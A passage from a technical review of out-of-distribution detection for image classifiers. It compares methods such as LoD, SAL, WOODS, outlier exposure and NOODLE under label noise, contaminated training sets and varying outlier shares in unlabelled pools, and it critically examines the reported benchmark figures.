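At π = 0.1, the 32 pool images in a batch include about 29 ID images and 3 outliers, so 90% of the "unknown" labels are wrong. But the batch also has 96 correctly labelled ID images, so only about 23% of its roughly 125 ID images have a wrong label. Most images in a group of similar cats will therefore be labelled "cat".

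The loss as printed makes the noise worse than this count suggests, because it averages the labelled images and the pool images separately and then adds the two averages. Each pool image therefore has three times the weight of a labelled one, and by weight 0.9 / (1 + 0.9), or 47%, of the training signal on ID images is wrong. Averaging each group separately cancels the advantage in numbers that Geng and colleagues cite when they argue that correct labels dominate.

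Even at 47%, the losses of ID images and outliers should differ. If the network had unlimited data and the two distributions didn't overlap, it would ideally predict "unknown" with probability 0.47 for an ID image, which gives a loss of 0.75, and with probability 1 for an outlier, which gives a loss of zero. Outliers that resemble known classes are harder to find. The blurry vehicles from the outlier exposure example, which are four times as common among outliers as among ID images, would have a loss of 0.57. K-means would probably group them with the ID images, so the detector would train without some of the most useful outliers.

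Under the printed loss formula, changing the ratio of labelled to pool images in a batch shouldn't affect their relative weight. But on CIFAR-100 with Places as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 10.50% with one labelled image per six pool images to 3.34% with three labelled images per pool image. The code may weight images differently from the formula, or the network may memorise fewer labels when each pool image appears less often in training. At six labelled images per pool image, FPR95 rose slightly to 3.91% on Places but kept falling on Textures.

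### Which theory covers one-sided noise

Geng and colleagues support their filter with a lemma from Liu, Razavian and colleagues. The lemma applies to two classes whose labels are equally likely to be wrong, with an error rate below one half. It doesn't cover LoD's noise, because ID images often have the wrong label and outliers never do.

The bound that follows has another problem. Geng and colleagues adapt it from Yue and Jha's analysis of a simple two-class model. If v is the direction that separates the classes and θ the classifier's weight vector, then apart from sampling error

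mean loss of ID images − mean loss of outliers ≥ 1 − 2 · exp( −θ·v + ‖θ‖²σ²/2 )

where σ is the spread within each class. The right side is positive only if θ·v is above 0.69. But in Liu, Razavian and colleagues' proof, the early phase ends as soon as θ·v reaches 0.1, where the bound is −0.81 at best. It therefore guarantees no gap during the phase that the lemma describes.

In this model, an example with θ·x = a has a loss of log(1 + e^a) under the wrong label and log(1 + e^(−a)) under the correct one, a gap of exactly a. The expected gap is therefore θ·v, which is positive once the classifier points in roughly the right direction. The bound fails because it is loose, though the model still has the wrong kind of noise for LoD.

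A theorem by Gui and colleagues fits better. Under it, among examples with the same observed label, the correctly labelled ones have lower loss if the noise is "diagonally dominant". This means that an image is more likely to keep its true label than to get any other particular label, and that each label is more likely for its own class than for any other class. As *LiLAW* (2025) notes, this can hold even if most of the labels in a class are wrong. Both conditions hold in LoD, since even by the less favourable count, an ID image keeps its label with probability 0.53 and becomes "unknown" with probability 0.47, while an outlier is always "unknown".

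Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) similarly show in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that an ideal classifier still ranks examples correctly if the shares of wrong labels in the two classes add up to less than one. In LoD, the shares are 0 among the labelled images and 0.9 in the pool. When one set is clean, the problem is the same as learning from an ID sample and a mixed pool, which is the setting behind WOODS. LoD's filter therefore uses much the same statistical argument as WOODS, but to select images.

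Neither theorem rules out memorisation. Gui and colleagues allow each of the network's predicted probabilities to differ from the ideal network's by up to 0.26 in this case, but a network that has memorised the pool differs by more.

The experiments suggest that memorisation wasn't a serious problem on these data sets. Training for 500 epochs instead of 100 lowered FPR95 on Textures from 4.79% to 3.60%, and larger networks did slightly better than the standard one. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the large number of correct labels, which would prolong the early phase. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may also have slowed memorisation.

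Outliers could be harder for LoD to separate in real pools. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise people's labelling mistakes more easily than artificial ones at the same error rate, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. LoD's wrong labels don't depend on an image's appearance as long as the pool's ID images resemble the labelled ones. But if all the cartoon cats are in the pool, the network can learn to label cartoons "unknown", which lowers their loss and causes LoD to select them as outliers.

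### Results on standard and harder tests

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and a matched pool at π = 0.1, LoD had an average FPR95 of 1.63%, compared with 1.88% for SAL. Almost three-quarters of this 0.25-point difference came from the Textures test set. Both methods had an FPR95 close to zero on three of the five test sets, so these tests can show little difference between them.

Geng and colleagues therefore built harder tests, mostly by dividing the classes of a single data set into known classes and unknown ones, which served as outliers. For CIFAR-10, they chose six classes at random as known and left four unknown. For Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes were known and 180 unknown. The two tests in the middle of the table use four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Each FPR95 value is an average over five random choices of classes, at π = 0.1.

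| Method | CIFAR-10 split | 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Tiny-ImageNet split | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 30.83% | 11.40% | 22.21% | 82.30% | 36.69% |
| WOODS | 32.33% | 22.39% | 22.12% | 74.60% | 37.86% |
| SAL | 12.95% | 4.76% | 10.66% | 48.35% | 19.18% |
| LoD | 2.56% | 1.50% | 1.96% | 47.61% | 13.41% |

LoD's advantage is large on the three CIFAR tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, its FPR95 is almost the same as SAL's, and it still accepts nearly half the outliers. Its AUROC there is higher (91.55%, compared with 86.71%), so it ranks more pairs of ID images and outliers correctly, but it separates the least typical ID images, which set the threshold, from outliers about as poorly as SAL does.

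As in SAL's tests on near outliers, the pool's outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers, so the results don't show whether LoD can recognise similar classes it has never seen.

LoD also had a lower FPR95 than SAL when the pool's outliers came from a different source than the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and 25,000 of the 300K Random Images as the pool's outliers, FPR95 averaged 5.67% for LoD, 8.08% for SAL and 9.76% for WOODS over five other data sets. When training used cropped Tiny-ImageNet pictures and testing used resized ones, FPR95 was 23.54% for LoD and 43.11% for SAL. With the two swapped, it was 9.67% for LoD and 19.30% for SAL.

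## Wrong labels and foreign images in the labelled training set

The methods for mixed pools all rely on a labelled set, which may itself contain wrong labels and foreign images.

### How 20 detectors cope with wrong labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied wrong labels without foreign images or a pool. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (with its 100 classes and with 20 broader ones), and on the part of Clothing1M that has both scraped and correct labels. The six resulting training sets had real errors, at rates from 9% to 40%. For each, they made two artificial versions with the same error rate. In the first, every image is equally likely to get a wrong label, and every wrong class is equally likely. In the second, people's typical confusions between classes remain, but an image's appearance no longer affects its chance of an error.

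There were 22 training sets, including the four correctly labelled ones. They trained three architectures (ResNet18, MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer) on each set, with three random seeds and two stopping points, which gave 396 classifiers. They applied 20 detectors that need no extra training to each classifier, and took the median AUROC over seven OOD test sets, including satellite images, food and textures. They always used correct labels for testing.

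Even with 9% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5%. The table shows the best AUROC that five of the detectors reached on each training set. The noisy columns are for training sets with real label errors.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, correct | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, correct | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, correct | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
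| Gram | 94.5% | 88.6% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 86.7% | 80.1% | 75.0% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Energy score | 91.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| Softmax score | 91.3% | 82.5% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 77.6% | 66.0% |

The first three detectors held up best. They compare an image's internal features with those of the training images instead of using the class probabilities. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and measures the distance to the closest one. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the k-th closest training image. Gram checks whether the correlations between features at several depths in the network fall within the range seen for each class in training.

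These figures are optimistic because each is the best result from 18 classifiers, and choosing that classifier requires known outliers. The choice matters most for Gram, which did well with ResNet18 but often scored below chance with the other two architectures.

### Detectors mistake the classifier's errors for outliers

Why do wrong labels hurt the softmax score so much? Humblot-Renaux and colleagues split the ID test images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Because AUROC counts pairs of images, the total is a weighted average. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

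AUROC = a · AUROC_right + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong

The softmax score's median AUROC_wrong was about 50%, so it separated misclassified ID images from outliers no better than chance. This has little effect on the overall AUROC when the classifier is accurate. If AUROC_right is 95%, the overall AUROC is 92.8% at 95% accuracy but only 77% at 60% accuracy.

Only four detectors had a median AUROC_wrong of at least 60%: Gram, Mahalanobis, a multi-layer version of Mahalanobis, and ViM, which combines logits with features. None of the other 16 exceeded 55%. AUROC_wrong depended little or not at all on the classifier's accuracy. A better classifier therefore raises the total mainly by making fewer mistakes, while the detector remains about as poor at telling those mistakes from outliers.

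An image of a cat that the network can't distinguish from a dog gets a low softmax score, as an image of a bridge may. The cat's features can still lie close to those of many training images, which a distance-based score can detect. Whether the cat's low softmax score is a fault depends on the application. An operator who sends every doubtful image to a person for review may want to catch misclassified cats as well as bridges.

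At the same error rate, real and artificial label errors gave similar accuracy, but uniformly random errors usually harmed detection most and real ones least. With 40% uniform errors on ten classes, the best prediction for even a clear photo of a cat gives "cat" a probability of only 0.60, so confidence drops on every ID image. If the errors fall mainly on ambiguous images, the network can stay confident about the clear ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend uniform errors as a worst-case test. Clothing1M is an exception, where the softmax score's best AUROC was 66.0% with real errors and 73.9% with uniform ones.

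Stopping training early helped almost every detector. The Mahalanobis detector worked better with class averages from the whole noisy training set than with averages from a much smaller, correctly labelled validation set. On fine-grained bird and aircraft datasets, all 20 detectors did poorly at separating misclassified images from images of unknown species or aircraft models, even when the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

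### Noise transition matrices

Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, argue that methods for learning from wrong labels, which aim to restore accuracy, aren't enough to restore out-of-distribution detection. They add a second step that works on the features.

Their first step often uses a noise transition matrix T. The entry T_ij is the probability that an image of class i carries the label j. If the network gives the true classes the probabilities p_i, the probability of seeing the label j is

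q_j = Σ_i p_i · T_ij

Training then compares the labels with q instead of p. Suppose 20% of cats are labelled "dog" and 10% of dogs are labelled "cat". If the network gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of being a cat, the probability of the label "dog" is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235. If the photograph is labelled "dog", the loss is 1.45 instead of 3.00. Over many cats, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.8 for "cat", while the corrected loss is lowest when it predicts 1, because q then matches the frequencies of the labels.

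Finding T is the hard part. Al Azad and Ibrahim start with the identity matrix, which represents no label errors, and learn T together with the network. But the labels alone may not determine T. If T stays at the identity, a network that gives every cat image a 0.8 probability of being a cat fits the labels as well as one trained with the correct T. Using a single matrix also assumes that all cat images are equally likely to be mislabelled, although people make more mistakes on ambiguous ones.

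### Cleaning the features with a low-rank decomposition

The second step relies on the tendency of features to form one cluster per class. With K classes, most of the features in a batch should lie close to a K-dimensional subspace, and what lies outside it may come from noise. For each batch, the method, NOODLE, does the following:

1. Put the images' feature vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H.
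2. Estimate the K directions that capture most of H, and collect them in a matrix Q.
3. Split H into a low-rank part, QQᵀH, and a remainder, H − QQᵀH.
4. Add the lengths of the remainder's columns to the corrected loss, multiplied by a constant λ.

If Q covers the first two of three features, an image with the features (3, 1, 0.5) has a remainder of length 0.5. Training minimizes the sum of these lengths rather than of their squares, so a few unusual images can keep a large remainder without distorting the subspace for the others.

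NOODLE stores the low-rank part of each training image's features. It scores a test image by the distance between that image's full features and the stored vectors, after scaling both to length one. An outlier with the features (1, 1, 4) is far from every stored vector because the stored vectors all have zero as their third coordinate.

K can't always equal the number of classes. With 100 classes and 64 images per batch, the remainder would be zero, since 64 vectors always fit in 100 dimensions. Al Azad and Ibrahim suggest setting K to the number of broader categories when there are many classes.

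### Does noise-robust training carry over to detection?

Al Azad and Ibrahim combined six existing noise-robust training methods with the nearest-neighbour score. The table gives the FPR95 of three of these combinations, NOODLE, and two detectors without noise-robust training, averaged over six OOD test sets. VolMinNet is another method that learns a transition matrix, and DivideMix treats images with a high loss as unlabelled. SNN is a variant of the nearest-neighbour score. Animal-10N contains animal photographs labelled by crowd workers.

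| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% uniform errors | CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | Animal-10N | CIFAR-100, 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49.70% | 32.48% | 70.44% | 43.20% |
| SNN | 65.99% | 30.87% | 31.43% | 43.15% |
| Transition matrix | 31.35% | 36.28% | 33.50% | 49.52% |
| VolMinNet | 33.96% | 37.52% | 29.26% | 56.65% |
| DivideMix | 38.82% | 39.32% | 34.27% | 56.28% |
| NOODLE | 27.34% | 27.94% | 25.25% | 36.54% |

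The last column is the best evidence that simple combinations can fail. All six noise-robust methods did worse there than both detectors without noise-robust training. But with uniform errors, five of the six beat the plain nearest-neighbour detector, most by a wide margin. With 17% human errors on CIFAR-10, the transition matrix also lowered FPR95 from 35.48% to 24.72%. Noise-robust training often improves detection and seems to fail mainly when human errors are very common. One possible reason is that human errors depend on the image, which a single matrix can't represent.

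NOODLE had the lowest FPR95 in all four columns, but the comparison favours it. The main tables show its best variant for each data set, while the six noise-robust methods all use the nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-100, the best variant didn't use a transition matrix, probably because a matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 entries to estimate. The feature step also helped when the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, with an FPR95 of 14.42% for NOODLE against 18.32% for the transition matrix alone.

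Some of the other figures are doubtful. Two contrastive detectors, CIDER and SSD+, had an FPR95 of about 98% even with correct labels, and Al Azad and Ibrahim acknowledge that both may need more tuning for the network used in the experiments. Symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, has an average of 34.53% in the main table for CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors, but 25.61% in the supplement. The lower figure would be better than NOODLE's, but it may come from a copying mistake, because the supplement's entries for two of the six test sets are almost identical.

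### Adding outliers with random labels

One response to wrong labels is to add randomly labelled images from outside the known classes. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label errors and added images from the 300K extract, each with a random CIFAR-10 label. With enough of these images, the network was more accurate than one trained without them. When they gave random labels to extra images of the known classes instead, accuracy fell.

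In their explanation, memorising random labels on outliers uses up some of the network's limited capacity, which slows its memorisation of wrong labels on cats and dogs. They found that the loss on the wrong labels did fall more slowly as they added outliers. Random labels on outliers also don't contradict anything the network needs to learn about the known classes, unlike random labels on more cats.

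Since a network eventually memorises fixed labels, their method draws new ones in every epoch. For an outlier whose random label is j, the gradient on the logit of class k is p_k − 1 if k = j and p_k otherwise. Averaged over all possible labels, this is p_k − 1/K, the gradient of outlier exposure, but the individual gradients never vanish. When a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the gradient of outlier exposure is zero, while a random label still raises its own logit with a gradient of size 0.9 and lowers each of the others with one of size 0.1. Wei and colleagues argue that this constant disturbance keeps the network out of the narrow solutions that fit individual wrong labels.

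These are the results for CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform errors, averaged over ten OOD test sets, three of which are artificial noise:

| Training | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 77.87% | 92.01% | 54.64% |
| Outlier exposure | 78.12% | 24.91% | 94.24% |
| Outliers with changing random labels | 86.29% | 13.43% | 96.67% |

Outlier exposure has the same average gradient but barely changed accuracy, so the gain in accuracy must come from the randomness. For detection, most of the benefit came from having outliers at all. Even with 40% of the labels wrong, plain outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 94.24%, higher than any of the 20 detectors in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' study at that error rate, though the test sets differ.

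The advantage was smaller on real errors. On Clothing1M, accuracy at the end of training rose from 68.23% to 72.38%, and adding the random labels to DivideMix raised its accuracy only from 73.83% to 74.35%. The method also needs a pool without images from the training classes, because any cats in the pool would get random labels too, which is the kind of noise that lowered accuracy.

### When foreign images carry a consistent label

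Wei and colleagues also replaced 40% of CIFAR-10's training images with CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary training still reached an accuracy of 88.45%, about ten points more than with 40% wrong labels. Foreign images therefore reduce accuracy less than wrong labels do, at least when the foreign images' labels are unrelated to their content.

In a web scrape, even a wrong label is related to the image's content. Qin, Chen and colleagues point out that a search for "drumstick", the musical instrument, returns mostly pictures of chicken. If those pictures had random labels, the labels would cancel out and train the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes. When they are all labelled "drumstick", they train it to classify chicken as the instrument with high confidence, and a detector built on that network will probably accept chicken as familiar. Wei and colleagues say they didn't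 study foreign images that resemble their assigned class.

Li, Kang and Kim (2025), in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, propose a framework that adapts existing detectors to a training set containing foreign images. It alternates between training the detector and reweighting the images:

1. Train with a weight of 1 on every image.
2. Compute each training image's OOD score and estimate the share of foreign images.
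3. Turn the scores into weights along a smooth curve that falls from 1 to 0, with its midpoint set by the estimated share.
4. Train again, and repeat until the estimate settles.

The curve starts nearly flat and steepens over the rounds because early scores are unreliable. For detectors that can learn from negative examples, the weights fall to −1 instead of 0, so training pushes the model away from suspected foreign images. This resembles Latent Outlier Exposure, except that the user doesn't have to supply the contamination ratio. An earlier reweighting method, IAD, centres its curve on the median score, which in effect assumes that half the training set is foreign.

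In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits and the foreign images were letters. The table shows AUROC for two detectors, DB and VOS. In this study, both use a network that learns to reconstruct images. With no letters in the training set, both had an AUROC of 100%.

| Letters in the training set | DB | DB + framework | VOS | VOS + framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.1% | 91.4% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
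| 2% | 75.7% | 88.6% | 82.3% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 59.2% | 82.4% | 72.1% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 52.1% | 69.8% | 60.5% | 79.9% |

One letter among a hundred training images was enough to undo a perfect detection result. These letters came from the same collection as the test outliers, so the detectors learned to accept the kind of image they later had to reject. A scraped set with many unrelated kinds of foreign image may harm detection of any one kind less.

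On photographs, the loss was smaller, and the framework recovered most of it. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and 1% Tiny-ImageNet pictures mixed in, VOS had an AUROC of 57.2%, compared with 62.9% on clean data. The framework raised it to 62.1%. Co-teaching, an older method in which two networks pick low-loss images for each other, had already reached 60.9%. In Al Azad and Ibrahim's tests, the same method had an FPR95 of about 82% even with correct labels, so that run may have had a separate fault. The detectors are also weak because the networks are small, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

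Li, Kang and Kim also report estimates of the share of foreign images. These were within about 0.8 percentage points of the true values, which ranged from 1% to 5%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the foreign images, one detector had an AUROC of 13% after training on clean data, so it ranked most outliers as more familiar than ID images. Yet its estimate was almost exact when the true share was 1%. It is hard to see how scores that rank images in the wrong order could produce such an accurate estimate.

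### Finding foreign images in web-crawled sets

Contrastive learning gives altered copies of an image similar features and keeps the features of different images apart. It can help find foreign images without relying on labels. Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise*, found that a flat boundary through the resulting feature space almost separates foreign images from ID ones. They hypothesize that ID images attract other images of their class, while foreign images have no similar neighbours and end up pushed together on one side. They find the foreign images by clustering, then keep them for contrastive training, where they still help the network learn basic visual features.

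That result came from artificial mixtures, such as CIFAR-100 with ImageNet pictures. In *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) tested real web images, using a data set that replaces 20% to 80% of a small ImageNet subset with search results that people have confirmed are wrong. The separation was weaker, probably because wrong results still have something in common with the query. It improved when they took features from earlier layers, which respond to simpler patterns.

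To find the boundary, they trained a linear classifier on the contrastive features to predict an existing filter's rough guesses. The linear classifier smooths out many of the filter's mistakes. They started from two filters, PLS and RRL. PLS flags images with a high training loss, and RRL flags images whose neighbours have other labels. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the images each filter kept. The table shows the ordinary classifier's accuracy.

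| Training images | 20% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Kept by PLS | 59.5% | 45.1% |
| Kept by RRL | 58.9% | 43.1% |
| Kept by the linear filter, from PLS | 58.6% | 41.3% |
| Kept by the linear filter, from RRL | 58.0% | 41.7% |
| Only the correct ones | 60.2% | 46.2% |

Removing images with the linear filter gave better results than keeping every image, but worse results than using the less accurate filters it started from. The number of correct images lost doesn't explain the worse results, because at 20% noise the linear filter kept more of the correct images (89.3%) than PLS did (81.9%).

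The linear filter's losses matter because the correct images it dropped were mostly pictures of an object on a plain black or white background, which are some of the clearest examples of their class. Contrastive learning groups such pictures by their background, whatever they show, so correct and foreign ones end up together. PLS keeps most of the correct ones because a network learns them quickly. A simpler explanation also applies at 80% noise, where the linear filter that started from PLS caught only 31.7% of the wrong images.

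Albert, Valmadre and colleagues therefore switch between PLS and the linear filter every epoch, so that neither filter's weaknesses persist throughout training. Alternating raised accuracy at 20% noise from 62.30% to 64.20%, about the same as perfect filtering (64.10%), when used within the full PLS training method, which also assigns new labels to images it flags as noisy. In this setting, the linear filter alone also beat PLS at 20% and 40% noise, but not at 60% or 80%. On a 50-class part of WebVision, alternating raised accuracy from 79.01% to 81.28%, but it reached only 78.68% in a separate test without contrastive pre-training.

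The separation holds only for images the contrastive network has trained on, so it can be used to clean a training set but not to flag new inputs. These experiments also measured only classification accuracy. Losing the images could matter even more for a detector, because a network that has rarely seen a known object on a plain background may treat a new picture of that kind as unfamiliar.

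## How the share of outliers in the pool changes the results

Most of the results so far each use a single OOD share, usually 0.1 or 0.5. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also trained on pools with five different shares, from π = 1.0 down to 0.05. They used CIFAR-100 as the known data and took the pool's outliers from 300K Random Images. The first three columns give the FPR95 on held-out images from the same outlier dataset. The last three give the average FPR95 over five other test sets: house numbers, textures and three sets of scene photographs.

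| OOD share π | Outlier exposure, 300K | Energy loss, 300K | WOODS, 300K | Outlier exposure, other sets | Energy loss, other sets | WOODS, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44.29% | 43.42% | 45.61% | 44.95% | 46.88% | 46.58% |
| 0.5 | 53.70% | 48.12% | 45.00% | 53.14% | 51.77% | 47.87% |
| 0.2 | 65.40% | 56.07% | 49.87% | 64.70% | 57.47% | 50.79% |
| 0.1 | 72.18% | 64.24% | 55.51% | 73.62% | 62.70% | 54.31% |
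| 0.05 | 75.33% | 66.91% | 62.48% | 75.37% | 64.89% | 59.12% |

The three methods are effectively tied on a pure pool, since WOODS's 45.61% has a standard error of 3 points. When half the pool is ID, WOODS does no worse on the 300K images than it did with a pure pool, while outlier exposure loses more than nine points. From the top row to the bottom, outlier exposure loses 31 points and WOODS loses 17.

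At π = 0.05, outlier exposure does slightly worse on the other test sets than the energy score of a network trained without a pool (72.12%). It still does better than the softmax score of a network trained without a pool (79.94%), which is the closer comparison because outlier exposure normally uses the softmax score.

The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, with lower error rates. On the 300K images, the error rate of outlier exposure rises from 10.43% with a pure pool to 33.69% at π = 0.05, and that of WOODS rises from 10.01% to 24.39%. Classification accuracy hardly depends on the share of outliers. On CIFAR-100, it stays between 75.3% and 75.9% for WOODS and between 72.9% and 75.0% for outlier exposure.

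These numbers overstate the harm that ID images do, because lowering π also removes outliers. Every batch holds 128 pool images, so lowering π from 1.0 to 0.05 cuts the outliers from 128 per batch to about six. The loss averages over the batch, so the outliers' total weight falls by a factor of twenty. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned the weight of the outlier exposure term only between 0.1 and 1, too narrow a range to make up for that. They don't report a control run with six outliers per batch, the same low weight and no ID images, which would separate the effect of adding ID images from the effect of removing outliers.

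### Filters are less sensitive to the share, but not always better

With matched pools the error rates are much lower. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* varies the share for SAL and three other methods, and *LoD* adds its own results at three of the shares. These are averages over the five CIFAR-100 test sets:

| OOD share π | Outlier exposure | WOODS | SAL | LoD |
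|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.61% | 9.33% | 2.79% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 18.89% | 7.80% | 1.88% | 1.63% |
| 0.2 | 18.15% | 8.29% | 1.73% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 14.26% | 6.74% | 1.40% | 1.05% |
| 0.9 | 7.10% | 3.64% | 1.75% | 0.65% |

In the WOODS column, the value at π = 0.1 is for the variant with a separate head, whereas ordinary WOODS had 11.53%. The SAL paper doesn't specify which version produced the other rows. The LoD paper repeats the SAL paper's numbers for the older methods, so the match between the two papers is not a replication.

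SAL's average changes by less than 1.5 percentage points over the range of π. It is lowest at π = 0.5 and then rises slightly, mainly because the rate on Places365 goes from 1.27% to 2.79%. The differences between good methods on these test sets are small, so the case for filtering is weaker than it looks.

The harder tests in the LoD paper tell a different story. Here are the results for six known and four unknown classes of CIFAR-10:

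| OOD share π | Outlier exposure | Energy loss | WOODS | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.83% | 38.36% | 32.33% | 12.95% | 2.56% |
| 0.5 | 13.77% | 9.16% | 17.89% | 12.76% | 2.32% |
| 0.9 | 6.40% | 2.95% | 12.82% | 12.95% | 2.19% |

SAL stays at about 13% however clean the pool is, probably because it discards outliers that its classifier confidently mistakes for known classes, and a cleaner pool doesn't prevent this. At π = 0.9, training on the whole pool with the energy loss works much better than SAL. LoD trains its detector much as SAL does but selects different candidates, and it has no such floor.

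So a filter can hurt results more than it helps when the pool is already fairly clean, though the point where this happens varies. On the CIFAR-10 split, the energy loss overtakes SAL somewhere between π = 0.1 and 0.5, but on the Tiny-ImageNet split, SAL is still ahead at π = 0.9 (49.19% for SAL against 58.84% for the energy loss).

### Is it better to have matched outliers or a pure pool?

An operator may have to choose between logs from the deployed system, which contain the relevant outliers among many ID images, and a cleaned web collection whose outliers differ from those in deployment. The experiments by Katz-Samuels and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Each value is an average over the same five test sets.

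| Pool | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 | WOODS, CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | WOODS, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, π = 0.1 | 18.89% | 11.53% | 7.38% | 3.77% |
| Mismatched, π = 1.0 | 44.95% | 46.58% | 5.08% | 4.95% |
| Mismatched, π = 0.1 | 73.62% | 54.31% | 17.92% | 9.64% |

On CIFAR-100, using matched outliers matters far more than keeping ID images out of the pool. Outlier exposure does better with a pool that has one matched outlier for every nine ID images than with one made up entirely of other outliers. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure does better with the pool of other outliers, and WOODS does about equally well with either. The matched pools also had an advantage in this comparison, because their networks trained for 100 epochs and the others for 50.

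The CIFAR-100 results vary widely between test sets. For outlier exposure, nearly three-quarters of the average advantage of matching comes from house numbers (1.57% with the matched pool, 46.45% with the pure one) and LSUN-Resize (0.93% and 51.26%). House numbers all look alike, and LSUN-Resize may have the same sort of resizing artifact that Yang and colleagues found in Tiny-ImageNet, which would make it easy to recognise after a few examples. On the much more varied Places365, the pure mismatched pool was slightly better (55.66%, against 60.24% with the matched pool).

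Results with the 300K images support this. When these images are both the pool's outliers and the test outliers, the pool is matched by definition, yet outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 72.18% at π = 0.1, only slightly better than its 73.62% average on the mismatched sets. Matching seems to help a lot when the outliers are of a few kinds but very little when they could be anything. It would probably help more for a camera above a conveyor belt than for a public photo service.

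Filtering can recover much of the performance lost to a contaminated pool. On CIFAR-10 with the 300K pool at π = 0.1, SAL had an FPR95 of 10.20% on other 300K images, about the same as outlier exposure with a pure pool (10.43%). On the five mismatched sets, its FPR95 was 7.50%, which closes roughly four-fifths of the gap between 17.92% and 5.08%. These results cover one data set at one share, and the SAL paper's own sweeps all use matched pools.

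### How many of the candidates are true outliers

The SAL paper also measures the filter itself, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and Textures as the outliers. From its two error rates one can work out what share of the candidates are really OOD:

candidate purity = π·c / ( π·c + (1 − π)·f )

where c is the share of outliers the filter catches and f the share of ID images it flags.

| OOD share π | ID images flagged | Outliers caught | Candidates that are OOD | FPR95 of the final detector |
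|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 63% | 52% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 70% | 68% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 78% | 81% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 80% | 94% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 74% | 99% | 5.88% |

(The paper also reports 4.8% of ID images flagged at π = 1.0, where the pool has none. At least that value must come from other images.)

The odds that a candidate is an outlier are the odds in the pool, π/(1 − π), multiplied by c/f. The ratio c/f stays between 15 and 21 in every row, so the filter multiplies the odds by about the same factor whatever the share of outliers in the pool. About half the candidates are outliers when π is 0.05, and about nine in ten are when π is about a third.

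Below the tested range, purity falls quickly. If the rates at π = 0.1 still held at π = 0.01, the filter would flag 70 of the 100 outliers in a pool of 10,000 images, along with 366 ID images. Only 16% of the candidates would be outliers. The rates shift with π, but using those measured at π = 0.05 gives 17%.

In the table, the candidates' purity drops from 99% to 52% with almost no effect on FPR95, so the second stage evidently tolerates considerable noise. Blanchard and colleagues' result on mixed samples gives a reason to expect this. But Textures may be less sensitive to such noise than other datasets. On Places365, SAL's FPR95 was 1.27% at π = 0.5 and 6.21% at π = 0.05, so the share of outliers does matter there. We can't tell whether impure candidates are the cause without the filter's error rates on Places365.

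The images that the filter leaves behind can also be useful. At π = 0.1, adding them to the labelled images used to train SAL's detector lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 1.88% to 1.72%, though it raised FPR95 on house numbers from 0.07% to 1.23%. With the Textures error rates, only about 3% of the leftover images are outliers at π = 0.1. At π = 0.9, about 71% would be, and adding them would teach the detector to accept outliers.

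### Estimating the share from the pool itself

Several methods would be easier to set up if the operator knew π. ATOM has to skip enough of the hardest images, Medix has to stop removing images at the right time, and Latent Outlier Exposure needs π as an input. In principle, the operator can estimate π from the pool and a sample of labelled ID images.

Statisticians study this problem as mixture proportion estimation. The setting is usually positive-unlabelled learning, where a classifier learns from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of two. With ID images as the positive class, it is the same problem as a wild pool. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, propose an estimator called best bin estimation, which builds on the acceptance rates behind WOODS. If a detector accepts a fraction a_in of ID images and a_out of outliers, then

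a_pool / a_in = (1 − π) + π · a_out / a_in

The second term can't be negative, so the ratio is never below 1 − π. It equals 1 − π when the threshold is so strict that no outlier passes. The method therefore does the following:

1. Train a classifier to tell labelled images from pool images.
2. Score held-out images from both sets.
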